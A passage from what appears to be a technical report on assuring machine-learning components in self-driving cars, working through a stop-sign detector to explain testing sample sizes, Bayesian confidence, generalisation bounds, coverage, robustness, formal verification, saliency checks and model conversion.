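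A team could also reduce the number of tests by proving the program correct on some of its inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that if the proof covers all but a fraction *w* of the inputs the program will meet, the number of tests falls by a factor of 1/*w*. Proving 99% would reduce 3 billion tests to 30 million, all drawn from the unproven 1%. This is a distant prospect for neural networks, because current proofs mostly cover small regions around individual inputs.

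### What simulation can add

Simulated driving makes it practical to run the large number of tests needed. A team could run 30 million simulated approaches and, if the detector missed none, calculate a miss rate below 1 in 10 million. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but point out that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment works properly and whether correct answers are reliably told from wrong ones.

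For a camera-based detector, the simulated images are another source of doubt. Suppose the simulator leaves out something, such as a reflection from a wet lorry, that makes the detector miss the sign on 1 in 100,000 real approaches. The true miss rate is then at least 100 times the calculated limit. To rule out every such cause at that frequency, the team would have to make about 300,000 real approaches, the kind of testing simulation was meant to replace.

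Simulation is still useful below that level of proof if the team validates it. One way is to record real approaches, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the detector's results sign by sign. As with synthetic images, the individual misses need to match as well as the totals. If the detector missed 20 of 1,000 signs on the road and 20 in the simulator, but only five of the missed signs were the same, the simulator would be reproducing the miss rate but not the causes, and the team would have little reason to trust it in conditions they had not compared.

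BMW's simulation relies less on artificial images because it starts from measured detection distances. Its results depend on those measurements and on assumptions about how sensor failures are linked.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A team usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as tests of an earlier detector, experience on other roads or a careful development process. Bayesian methods express the belief based on this evidence as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the new test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic without anyone noticing.

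*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that an expert can rarely be certain of a reliability claim and should state a degree of confidence in it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the expert can justify. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, it picks the one that gives the least confidence in the result.

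With no failures in *n* tests, the calculation is short. Let *a* be the assessor's prior confidence that the miss rate is no higher than a target ε, and let *b* be the less demanding limit that the team wants to claim. The lowest confidence in *b* that fits these beliefs is

*a*(1 − ε)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the detector misses no more than 1 sign in 100,000 needs it to detect about 8,300 signs without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1 in 10,000. That is little more than a quarter of the 29,956 signs in the ordinary test. With a prior confidence of 50%, the number rises to about 32,700, which is more than the ordinary test requires, so the prior gives no advantage.

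The saving therefore depends on the basis for the 90%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching 90% would require eight earlier detectors from the same process, all of which had met the target. Showing this by testing would have taken about 300,000 signs per detector. If an expert reaches 90% in some other way, an assessor should ask for the reasoning.

Earlier evidence also loses value when the car moves to new surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give failure-free driving from the old area a reduced weight and combine it with driving in the new one. This is more sensible than discarding the old evidence or counting it in full, but somebody still has to justify the weight.

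### What happens when the records lack detail

A conservative method can still give dangerously optimistic answers if the records are too coarse, as Salako and Muhammad showed in August 2026 in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow or stop a self-driving car's next action. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. Unlike detailed records, coarse ones don't show which kind of failure occurred, only that there was one.

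The study is mathematical and uses no fleet data. Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, covering detailed and coarse records and two kinds of prior belief. They apply the theorems to an example assessor who is 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and who needs 95% confidence in a chosen limit.

As long as the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of decisions, so the missing detail makes no difference. After a single failure, the required numbers differ. In one case, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before it fails. An assessor who has detailed records and believes that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ then needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. The analysis of coarse records requires roughly a thousandth of that. If 10,000 cars ran continuously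 and each made ten decisions a second, they would take over three years to reach the larger number and about a day to reach the smaller one.

If the assessor can't rule out the possibility that a good monitor never fails in a certain way, then after one such failure no amount of further success restores confidence. For example, a sceptic who believed that a good monitor never intervenes unnecessarily would take one unnecessary intervention as proof that this monitor is not good. Few assessors would believe this, but the extreme result shows how much a conservative calculation can depend on what the assessor is prepared to exclude.

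The practical remedy is to record the kind of every failure, which for the stop-sign detector means separating missed signs from false detections. Where old records don't give the kind, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest. Two failures of unknown kind can be split in three ways.

They also test the assumption that decisions are independent. In an example with a limit of 1 failure in 100 decisions, if the assessor is certain of independence, confidence rises with every success. If the assessor has any doubt, the conservative confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes can mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

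The study's targets are only illustrations, which Salako and Muhammad did not derive from ASIL D. They also assume that somebody can establish the right answer for every decision. This is difficult when the monitor has intervened, because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention.

### Why generalisation bounds are usually too loose

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that seems to avoid much of this testing. EASA asks for one in objective LM-04 of its concept paper (Issue 02), under which applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap *G* is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. A bound states that the gap is smaller than some tolerance ε with high probability:

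P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ.

The classic bound depends on the size of the training set, *N*, and on the VC dimension *d*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of examples that a family of models could label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the family is. In the version that EASA gives,

*G* < √{[*d* log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/δ)] / *N*}.

A flexible model needs a lot of data because it could fit its training examples by memorising them. With 52,000 images and a VC dimension of 10,000, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.67, so a detector with no errors in training could still be wrong on up to 67% of images in use. A bound that loose is almost useless to an approver. With a VC dimension of 1 million, which is not large for a neural network, reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

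The bounds are loose because the guarantee holds for every model in the family and every possible distribution of data, including ones far less orderly than road images. Real networks usually generalise much better than the guarantee implies. EASA accepts that the values for large models are often too large to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. It allows for sharper bounds in future and mentions that compressing a model can help to obtain them.

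For now, EASA points to bounds that come from a separate test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. For instance, by Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on 10,400 independent test images lies within 1.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. That would help to check a requirement of 95% recall per frame, but it is much too coarse for a limit of 1 in 10,000, where the formula for failure-free tests gives a tighter bound. Under objective LM-14, applicants must also use the test data to verify the bound they proposed.

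In practice, meeting LM-04 therefore requires ordinary testing, with the sample sizes that involves. Both kinds of bound also assume that images in operation come from the same distribution as the sample, so neither is guaranteed to hold if the car's operational profile changes.

### The failure rates that testing alone can support

The table below assumes 100 test cars that each drive for ten hours a day and meet ten stop signs an hour. It also assumes that every approach to a sign is independent and that no failures occur, so the true effort would be greater.

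| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free test | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 sign in 1,000 | 2,995 signs | Under a day |
| Misses fewer than 1 sign in 10,000 | 29,956 signs | 3 days |
| Misses fewer than 1 sign in 50,000 | 149,786 signs | 15 days |
| Misses fewer than 1 sign in 5 million | 15 million signs | 4 years |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | 3 million hours | 8 years |
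| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour | 3 billion hours | 8,200 years |

Missing labels, as well as driving time, limit how low a failure rate testing can show. If annotators overlook 1 sign in 1,000 and the detector misses the same signs, the test will record none of those misses, however long it lasts.

Allowing for this and for correlated signs, it seems realistic for a development team to show by testing alone a rate of about 1 miss in 10,000 signs, or perhaps 1 in 100,000 with a large fleet and very good labels. The equivalent hourly failure rate is roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. A manufacturer with 1,000 test cars could show 10⁻⁶ per hour in about 300 days if it did not change the model in that time. Each further tenfold reduction needs ten times as many cars, which manufacturers normally have only after release. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly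 describes the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

The hypothetical injury budget for the city car allowed it to miss only 1 sign in 5 million. A team whose tests support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would need a rate 500 times lower. The team could try to close that gap with a map or a second sensor, but would then have to show that these rarely fail on the same signs as the camera. Testing that directly would again take about 15 million signs.

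## Coverage, robustness and formal proof

Few teams can drive past 15 million stop signs to test a detector, so researchers have looked for evidence in the model itself. Some measure how much of the network the tests exercise. Others search for the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail, or prove that no change within a set limit can. Unlike road testing, a proof can cover infinitely many images, but they may not be the ones the detector will encounter in use.

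### Neuron coverage and defects

One photograph is enough for full code coverage of a neural network, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result, often replacing negative values with zero. It counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons.

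In DeepXplore's experiments, ten random inputs gave every network 100% code coverage but less than 34% neuron coverage. Neuron coverage was therefore harder to achieve, though not by much. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes an experiment that reached full neuron coverage from 25 images of handwritten digits, with some small values altered.

Researchers responded with stricter coverage criteria. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides the range of each neuron's output during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes others that follow paths through several layers.

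Coverage is useful for assurance only if tests with higher coverage find more defects. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) checked this on four image datasets and five models in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped similar wrong predictions and counted each group as one fault, since a hundred images misread for the same reason reveal only one problem. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults revealed by sets of natural images. Much of the earlier support for coverage had come from adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the model.

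The variety of the images was a better guide. The most successful measure was geometric diversity, which is the squared volume spanned by the images' feature lists. With two features per image, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a value of 1, while (1, 0) and the near-copy (0.9, 0.1) give only 0.01. A separate vision model extracts the features, so a team can choose varied images before running its own detector.

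*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from coverage for language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise, so the coverage criteria responded mainly to novelty. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced less than 5% more of them.

Some criteria also lack the basic properties of a coverage measure. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading criterion based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. The criterion's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order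 of the tests. The criterion also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues add that coverage differs from the ability to find faults, because one test that exposes a fault may cover very little. This is a fair defence of coverage in general. In the airbag code, a tester can read the condition of an untested branch and write the missing test, but a tester who finds a neuron in the stop-sign detector that no test has activated can't tell from it which photograph to take.

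Some evidence suggests that coverage-guided tests find different defects from other methods. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that these tests uncover fewer defects than tests that follow the model's gradients (how its output responds to small input changes). But retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects found by the coverage-guided ones. A team could reasonably use coverage to generate extra tests, but a high coverage figure should carry almost no weight in a safety case.

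### Robustness tests and the haze result

A robustness test changes an input in a defined way, increases the change step by step, and records where the component stops meeting its requirement. This resembles the boundary-value testing that ISO 26262 recommends for ordinary software, and Hawkins notes that ISO/PAS 8800 extends that method to AI components.

ISO/IEC 24029 is the general standard for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, gives a method for using the formal ones. Neither part sets a pass threshold, so the developer has to justify both the disturbance considered and the limit for passing.

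Hawkins's team tested the stop-sign detector with DeepCert, adding artificial haze to represent fog. The chosen model kept its mean average precision at the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. DeepCert mixes each pixel with a haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour.

The image is unchanged at a haze level ε of 0 and is uniform haze at 1, so a level of 0.5 halves the contrast between a sign and its surroundings.

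In real fog, the loss of contrast depends on distance. Under the exponential rule used earlier for synthetic images, contrast halves at about 23% of the visibility distance. The table gives the resulting speed limit, assuming the car needs ten frames to confirm a sign and then brakes comfortably.

| Visibility | Distance at which contrast halves | Highest speed for a comfortable stop |
|---|---|---|
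| 350 m | 81 m | 39 mph |
| 200 m | 46 m | 29 mph |
| 100 m | 23 m | 20 mph |
| 50 m | 12 m | 14 mph |

The safety requirement covers signs up to 80 metres away, so the haze result supports it only when visibility is at least about 350 metres. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, so the test covers light fog but not dense fog. Hawkins suggests renegotiating the system's requirements if verification shows that it can operate only up to a certain level of fog. The table shows what such a limit might look like.

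Even these figures are probably optimistic. A detector could reach 0.90 on average by recognising large, close signs through the haze while missing the small, distant ones that real fog hides most. The team should repeat the test for each range of sign sizes. Artificial haze also omits droplets on the lens, the glow of headlights and the extra noise when a camera amplifies a faint image. Driving past real signs in measured fog would show how much these effects matter, and could also provide the comparison with human drivers that Hawkins wants.

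A harsher test allows a small, independent change to every pixel and searches for the worst combination. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error most, and keeps the changes within the permitted limit. The changes can be too small for a person to notice.

Traffic-sign models do badly on such tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three networks that classify 43 types of German sign, two of them with an accuracy above 95%. Each test checked whether the classification of one image could change if every pixel value was allowed to change by between 1 and 15 units. The winning tool found pixel changes that altered the classification in 36 of 45 cases and could not settle the other nine. The networks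 were compact, with weights of only +1 or −1, so the result may not apply to an ordinary detector.

These exact pixel patterns are unlikely to occur naturally, so the 36 failures are weak evidence of how often a car would miss a sign. They matter more if somebody might attack the system. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist. The competition included 60 problems, many with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A simple tool that searched for them using projected gradient descent found none, while the winner found 45.

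### How to prove a property of a network

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof about every input in a region. It usually goes as follows:

1. **State the property.** For example, for every image within a given distance of this photograph, the score for "stop sign" must exceed all other scores.
2. **Bound the outputs.** Starting from the range of each input, the verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output, layer by layer.
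3. **Compare the final bounds with the property.** If even the worst value is acceptable, the proof is complete.
4. **Otherwise, split or solve.** The verifier divides the region and tries again on each part, or hands the problem to an exact solver.

A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let *x* be a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and let

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), score = 1.5 − *a* − *b*.

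The network reports a stop sign when the score is above zero. The property is that it reports a stop sign for every *x* in the range.

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. These bounds don't prove the property, because if both outputs were 1, the score would be −0.5. The outputs can't both be 1, since *a* reaches 1 only when *x* is positive and *b* only when *x* is negative, but simple ranges don't capture this relationship.

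Splitting the range at zero restores it. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. When *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

Tighter bounds can avoid the split. Over this range, *a* never exceeds (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. The *x* cancels when these limits are added, so *a* + *b* never exceeds 1 and the score is at least 0.5. Leading verifiers use straight-line limits of this kind and split only where these limits are too loose.

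If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the property would be false, because the score at *x* = 1 would be −0.1. The verifier would return *x* = 1 as a counterexample, and developers could run the network on that input to see the failure.

Verification quickly becomes harder as the network grows, because each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there are about 10⁹⁰ cases. The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network, because in a small region most neurons are either always on or always off, and the verifier can skip the alternatives.

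### From ACAS Xu to networks with 138 million parameters

The best-known early subject of formal proof was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the encounter. Its designers could state properties in physical terms, such as how the network must score "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

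In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 properties and disproved 47. An engineer still has to judge each disproved property, because the counterexample may be a dangerous encounter or one in which the advice hardly matters.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition has since grown to 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Nearly a third of those problems concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, so the overall percentage makes the tool look better than it is. The table gives its results on some other sets.

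| Task | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

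VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than the simple neurons in the example. An assessor who hears that a verifier can handle 138 million parameters should therefore also ask about the input region and the architecture.

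The closest match to the stop-sign detector is a simplified version of YOLO, the family of models that Hawkins uses. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring that at least one box still identify the object after small changes to the image. The images measured 52 by 52 pixels and the network was much smaller than the original, so these results are far from a proof for a full-size road detector.

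Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2 parts in 255, it classified 83.5% of the original photographs correctly, and 66.0% were proven to stay correctly classified under any such change. At 8 parts in 255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%, a loss of accuracy that would be unacceptable in a road sign detector.

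### What a proof leaves out

Most proofs about images establish only that the model's answer stays the same under small changes to a particular photograph. If the model overlooks a half-hidden sign, a verifier could prove that it also overlooks the sign under every small pixel change. The proof is useful only if the original answer is right, and only for that photograph. If the data contain no photographs of temporary stop signs at roadworks, there is nothing to start such a proof from, and proofs about permanent signs do not establish that the model recognises temporary ones.

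The region a proof covers is often tiny compared with the variation a car meets on the road. One set of competition problems covers camera movements of around ten micrometres, a distance a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set, which is a mathematical achievement but has no practical use for someone driving towards a junction.

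Safety depends on a broader property, such as "the model detects every pedestrian". A verifier can't check this because "pedestrian" has no formal definition. The lack of a definition also prevents a complete specification under ISO 26262.

Describing regions by a few physical quantities can make them more meaningful. DeepCert can do this with haze. A verifier can then check whether the model still classifies an image correctly at every haze level from 0 to 0.5, rather than letting every pixel vary independently. If it proved this for 930 of 1,000 sign images, the model would recognise at least 93% of them at every level in that range, including levels nobody tested. But DeepCert was designed for image classifiers, so extending such proofs to a detector that also draws boxes would take further work. Hawkins's figure of 0.90 is an average over a dataset and presumably comes from tests.

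A second approach puts an image generator in front of the model and verifies the two together. In one competition task, the generator draws a car at a chosen distance, using four other numbers to control the surroundings, and a second network estimates that distance using the picture. The winner proved 8 of 21 properties and disproved 12. The input regions checked this way contain recognisable scenes, but the proofs apply only to the generator's pictures, not to images from a real camera.

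Proofs are much more convincing for components with a modest number of measured inputs. The aviation company Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400–800 sensor values. Some of their properties require the estimate to move in the right direction as readings change. An engineer can judge whether such a property matters, and the winner settled all 62 properties. The battery estimator described earlier takes about 900 values, so similar proofs may be possible for it. Its developers could try to prove, for example, that the estimate never falls below a safe minimum when the voltage is high.

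A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier examined. Ashmore and colleagues describe how, when a property fails verification, the team goes back to collect more data or retrain the network. The team must then repeat every proof on the retrained network, including those that had succeeded.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different scores from identical weights.

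In the two-neuron example, the margin of 0.5 is far larger than any rounding error. If the margin were 0.000001, rounding error could make the network in the car violate the property that was proved. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed images that networks misclassified even though the images lay within regions a verifier had certified as safe.

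Rounding has also made the competition hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both would be right under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still scored, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

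A team can guard against rounding errors by requiring a margin larger than the greatest possible error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for it when running on a CPU. Either way, the calculation has to match the version of the network that runs in the vehicle, which may use less precise numbers than the version the team trained.

Verifiers also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. One tool received 955 penalties, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and received no penalties.

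False proofs are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody has a reason to recheck them. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the vision transformer set, compared with 123 for the winner. Those proofs may have been correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The vision transformer set was also unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples.

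An assessor should ask for the same result from two unrelated tools, or for a proof that a small independent program can check. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. For images, they usually produce a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. Some methods calculate how the model's score for that answer responds to small changes in each pixel, and others cover parts of the image and measure how much the score drops.

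Developers can use heat maps to find suspicious behaviour. If the map for a stop sign highlights the pole and the hedge behind it, the model may have learned to associate stop signs with hedges from the training data. To get evidence of a fault, which the heat map alone doesn't provide, the team can paste the same sign onto other backgrounds and count how often the model misses it.

A heat map can look like a convincing explanation of a network's output and still be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some popular methods produced almost the same heat maps as before, while others passed the test. The methods that failed were largely tracing the edges in the image, which people readily mistake for an explanation because objects have edges.

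A team that wants to rely on heat maps can run several checks on its own model:

- **Randomise the weights.** The map should change substantially.
- **Cover the highlighted pixels.** If hiding the top 10% lowers the stop-sign score from 0.97 to 0.20, while hiding a random 10% leaves it at 0.90, the map has found pixels that matter. The covered images look unlike real ones, however, which may account for some of the drop.
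- **Plant a known fault.** The team trains a copy of the model on images in which every stop sign has a small blue dot beside it. A useful method should highlight the dot.
- **Add slight noise.** If the score hardly changes, the map should not change much either.

The planted fault is probably the most informative check, because the team knows the right answer. But it covers only one kind of fault, and a method that finds a blue dot may miss a dependence on overall colour or time of day.

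Even a reliable heat map is weak support for a safety claim, because it covers only one image and a developer can choose favourable examples. A map centred on the sign shows where the influential pixels are, but the model could still confuse the sign with another of the same shape. The assessor should ask the developer to choose the images at random before producing any maps, and to report how many maps looked wrong and what the follow-up experiments found.

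By contrast, some models are simple enough to read directly. If a motor's estimated temperature is a weighted sum of four sensor readings, the weights fully explain the estimate for every input, and an engineer can compare them with the physics. When such a model performs well enough, using it helps an assessor more than adding any heat map to a neural network would.

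## Tools, conversion to the target hardware and later updates

Tests, proofs and heat maps each apply to one version of a model, and the version a team tests first is rarely the one that runs in the car. Developers convert the stop-sign detector to run on the car's onboard computer, and months later may retrain it to correct a weakness found on the road. After each change, the team has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

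### How the converted model can differ

Four steps can change the detector's behaviour on its way into the car:

- **Export.** A converter translates the network from the training software into an exchange format such as ONNX and removes the parts that only training needs. If the two formats treat the edges of an image differently, the exported network may process a slightly shifted picture.
- **Reduced precision.** Quantisation replaces 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit numbers that can take only 256 values.
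- **Compilation.** A compiler merges and reorders operations to make the network faster, which changes how the results round.
- **New hardware.** The onboard processor may use other mathematical libraries or add numbers in a different order. It may also be slower. At 15 frames a second instead of 30, a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres instead of 4.5 while it collects ten frames.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that engineers can verify a floating-point network only if they know the order of its operations, because rounding depends on that order. Graphics processors make this harder. EASA notes that they can have non-deterministic pipelining, which its existing hardware guidance does not cover.

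Rounding can change a classification. Suppose the last layer of a network receives two features with values 2 and 3. It calculates a score for each sign type by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The network outputs the sign type with the higher score.

| Sign type | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.24 and 0.44 | 1.80 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.6 |
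| No entry | 0.26 and 0.36 | 1.60 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.8 |

Rounding changed no weight by more than 0.04, but the answer changed from "stop" to "no entry". Rounding to one decimal place changes a weight by at most 0.05, so it can change the gap between these two scores by at most 2 × 0.05 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. If the original gap had been larger than 0.5, rounding could not have changed the answer.

Real quantisation is finer. With 256 values between −1 and 1, the gap would shift by at most 0.04, and "stop" would still have the highest score. But a real network has millions of weights in many layers, and the errors can build up. Images are at risk when two scores are already close, as with a faded or half-hidden sign. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that quantisation can change the predicted class of such inputs, and that engineers lack a principled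 way to identify the most sensitive ones.

### How often conversion goes wrong

Most conversion faults are obvious. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) traced 147 faults, nearly half of those it identified, to model conversion. The most common symptom was an error message about an unsupported operation. In about 4% of the 147, the conversion appeared to succeed but produced an unexpected model. Compiler bugs are often obvious too. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) cites a study in which 59% of them caused crashes.

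A conversion error that doesn't cause a crash during development can go unnoticed and reach vehicles on the road, whereas a crash delays the project. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 reported issues with ONNX converters and found that in a third of the failures, the converted model computed incorrect results. About three-quarters of the defects were in the step that translates individual operations. The study didn't count successful conversions, so it doesn't give the probability that a conversion goes wrong. It probably also understates the share of silent errors, because developers can't report a fault they haven't noticed.

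Experiments on models that converted successfully are more reassuring. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared models before and after conversion and found negligible differences in accuracy. For most models, no classification changed. However, two well-known image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, had high misclassification rates after conversion to Apple's CoreML format.

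*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two current compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT. Each check made many small random changes to an input and measured how often the compiled model gave a different answer from the original model. Of 840 checks, 817 showed that the two models disagreed on at most 1 in 1,000 of the altered inputs, 19 were inconclusive, and four showed a higher rate of disagreement. Compilers therefore usually preserve a model's decisions, but not reliably enough for a team to skip comparing the compiled model with the original.

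### A procedure for showing equivalence

The procedure below combines EASA's implementation objectives with a statistical comparison.

1. **Freeze both versions.** Record the weights, converter, compiler, settings and processor.
2. **Set the tolerances first.** State how far scores may differ, which decisions must stay the same and how long a frame may take.
3. **Compare after each step.** Run the same images through the original, exported, quantised and compiled versions, so that a difference points to the step that caused it.
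4. **Compare individual decisions.** Two versions could each find 9,700 of 10,000 signs and still disagree on 300 of them, if each found 150 that the other missed.
5. **Test enough inputs.** Li and colleagues calculate that if two versions disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs still have a 37% chance of showing no disagreement.
6. **Repeat the tests on the target.** EASA expects applicants to check performance, stability and robustness again on the converted model, then test it on the target computer and with the real sensors.

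For step 5, Li and colleagues use a test that accepts if the versions' disagreement rate is at or below a limit, rejects if the rate exceeds the limit by a chosen margin, and otherwise returns no verdict. Its confidence limits account for examining the results repeatedly. Each test covers only inputs close to one particular input, so 817 acceptances provide little evidence of how often the versions would disagree in traffic.

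For the car, the team can draw its inputs from recorded approaches to junctions instead. Let *p* be the rate at which the original misses signs and *d* the rate at which the converted version misses a sign that the original found. The converted version's miss rate is then at most

*p* + *d*.

If the original's tests support a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 and the comparison supports only a disagreement rate *d* of at most 1 in 1,000, the combined limit is about 1 in 900. The limit that Li and colleagues used would be far too loose here. To support 1 in 10,000 after conversion, the team could show a limit of 1 in 20,000 for both the original's miss rate and *d*. For *d*, that takes about 60,000 approaches without a disagreement. If each limit has 95% confidence, the combined limit is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

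Replaying the labelled verification recordings on the car's own computer is usually better than comparing the converted detector's outputs with the original's. If the converted detector finds the sign in all 29,956 approaches, the result applies to it directly. EASA also drops its objective on analysing platform differences when applicants verify all the model's properties on the target. The comparison is still useful for evidence that a team can't replay, and it doesn't need labelled images.

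### Which tools a team has to trust

A tool can harm safety by putting an error into the product or by failing to reveal one already there. Under ISO 26262, engineers consider both possibilities, then judge how likely it is that the tool's error will be prevented or detected. These judgements determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At the higher levels, engineers can cite earlier use of the tool, assess how its supplier developed it, validate it against its requirements or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For tools used at ASIL D whose errors are least likely to be caught, ISO 26262 highly recommends validation or development to a safety standard.

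| Tool | Possible error | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling software | Shifts or loses boxes | Search a sample of the original images |
| Data loader | Drops night images | Count the images at each stage with a separate program |
| Training framework | Calculates weight updates wrongly | Test the finished model |
| Converter or compiler | Changes decisions | Compare versions on the target |
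| Scoring script | Leaves out misses | Add known misses and check that the score falls |

The scoring script deserves more attention than it usually gets. If it skips every image in which the detector draws no box, it leaves out many of the missed signs, and recall may look close to perfect. No later step would correct this error, whereas a bad training run normally shows up as a poor test result.

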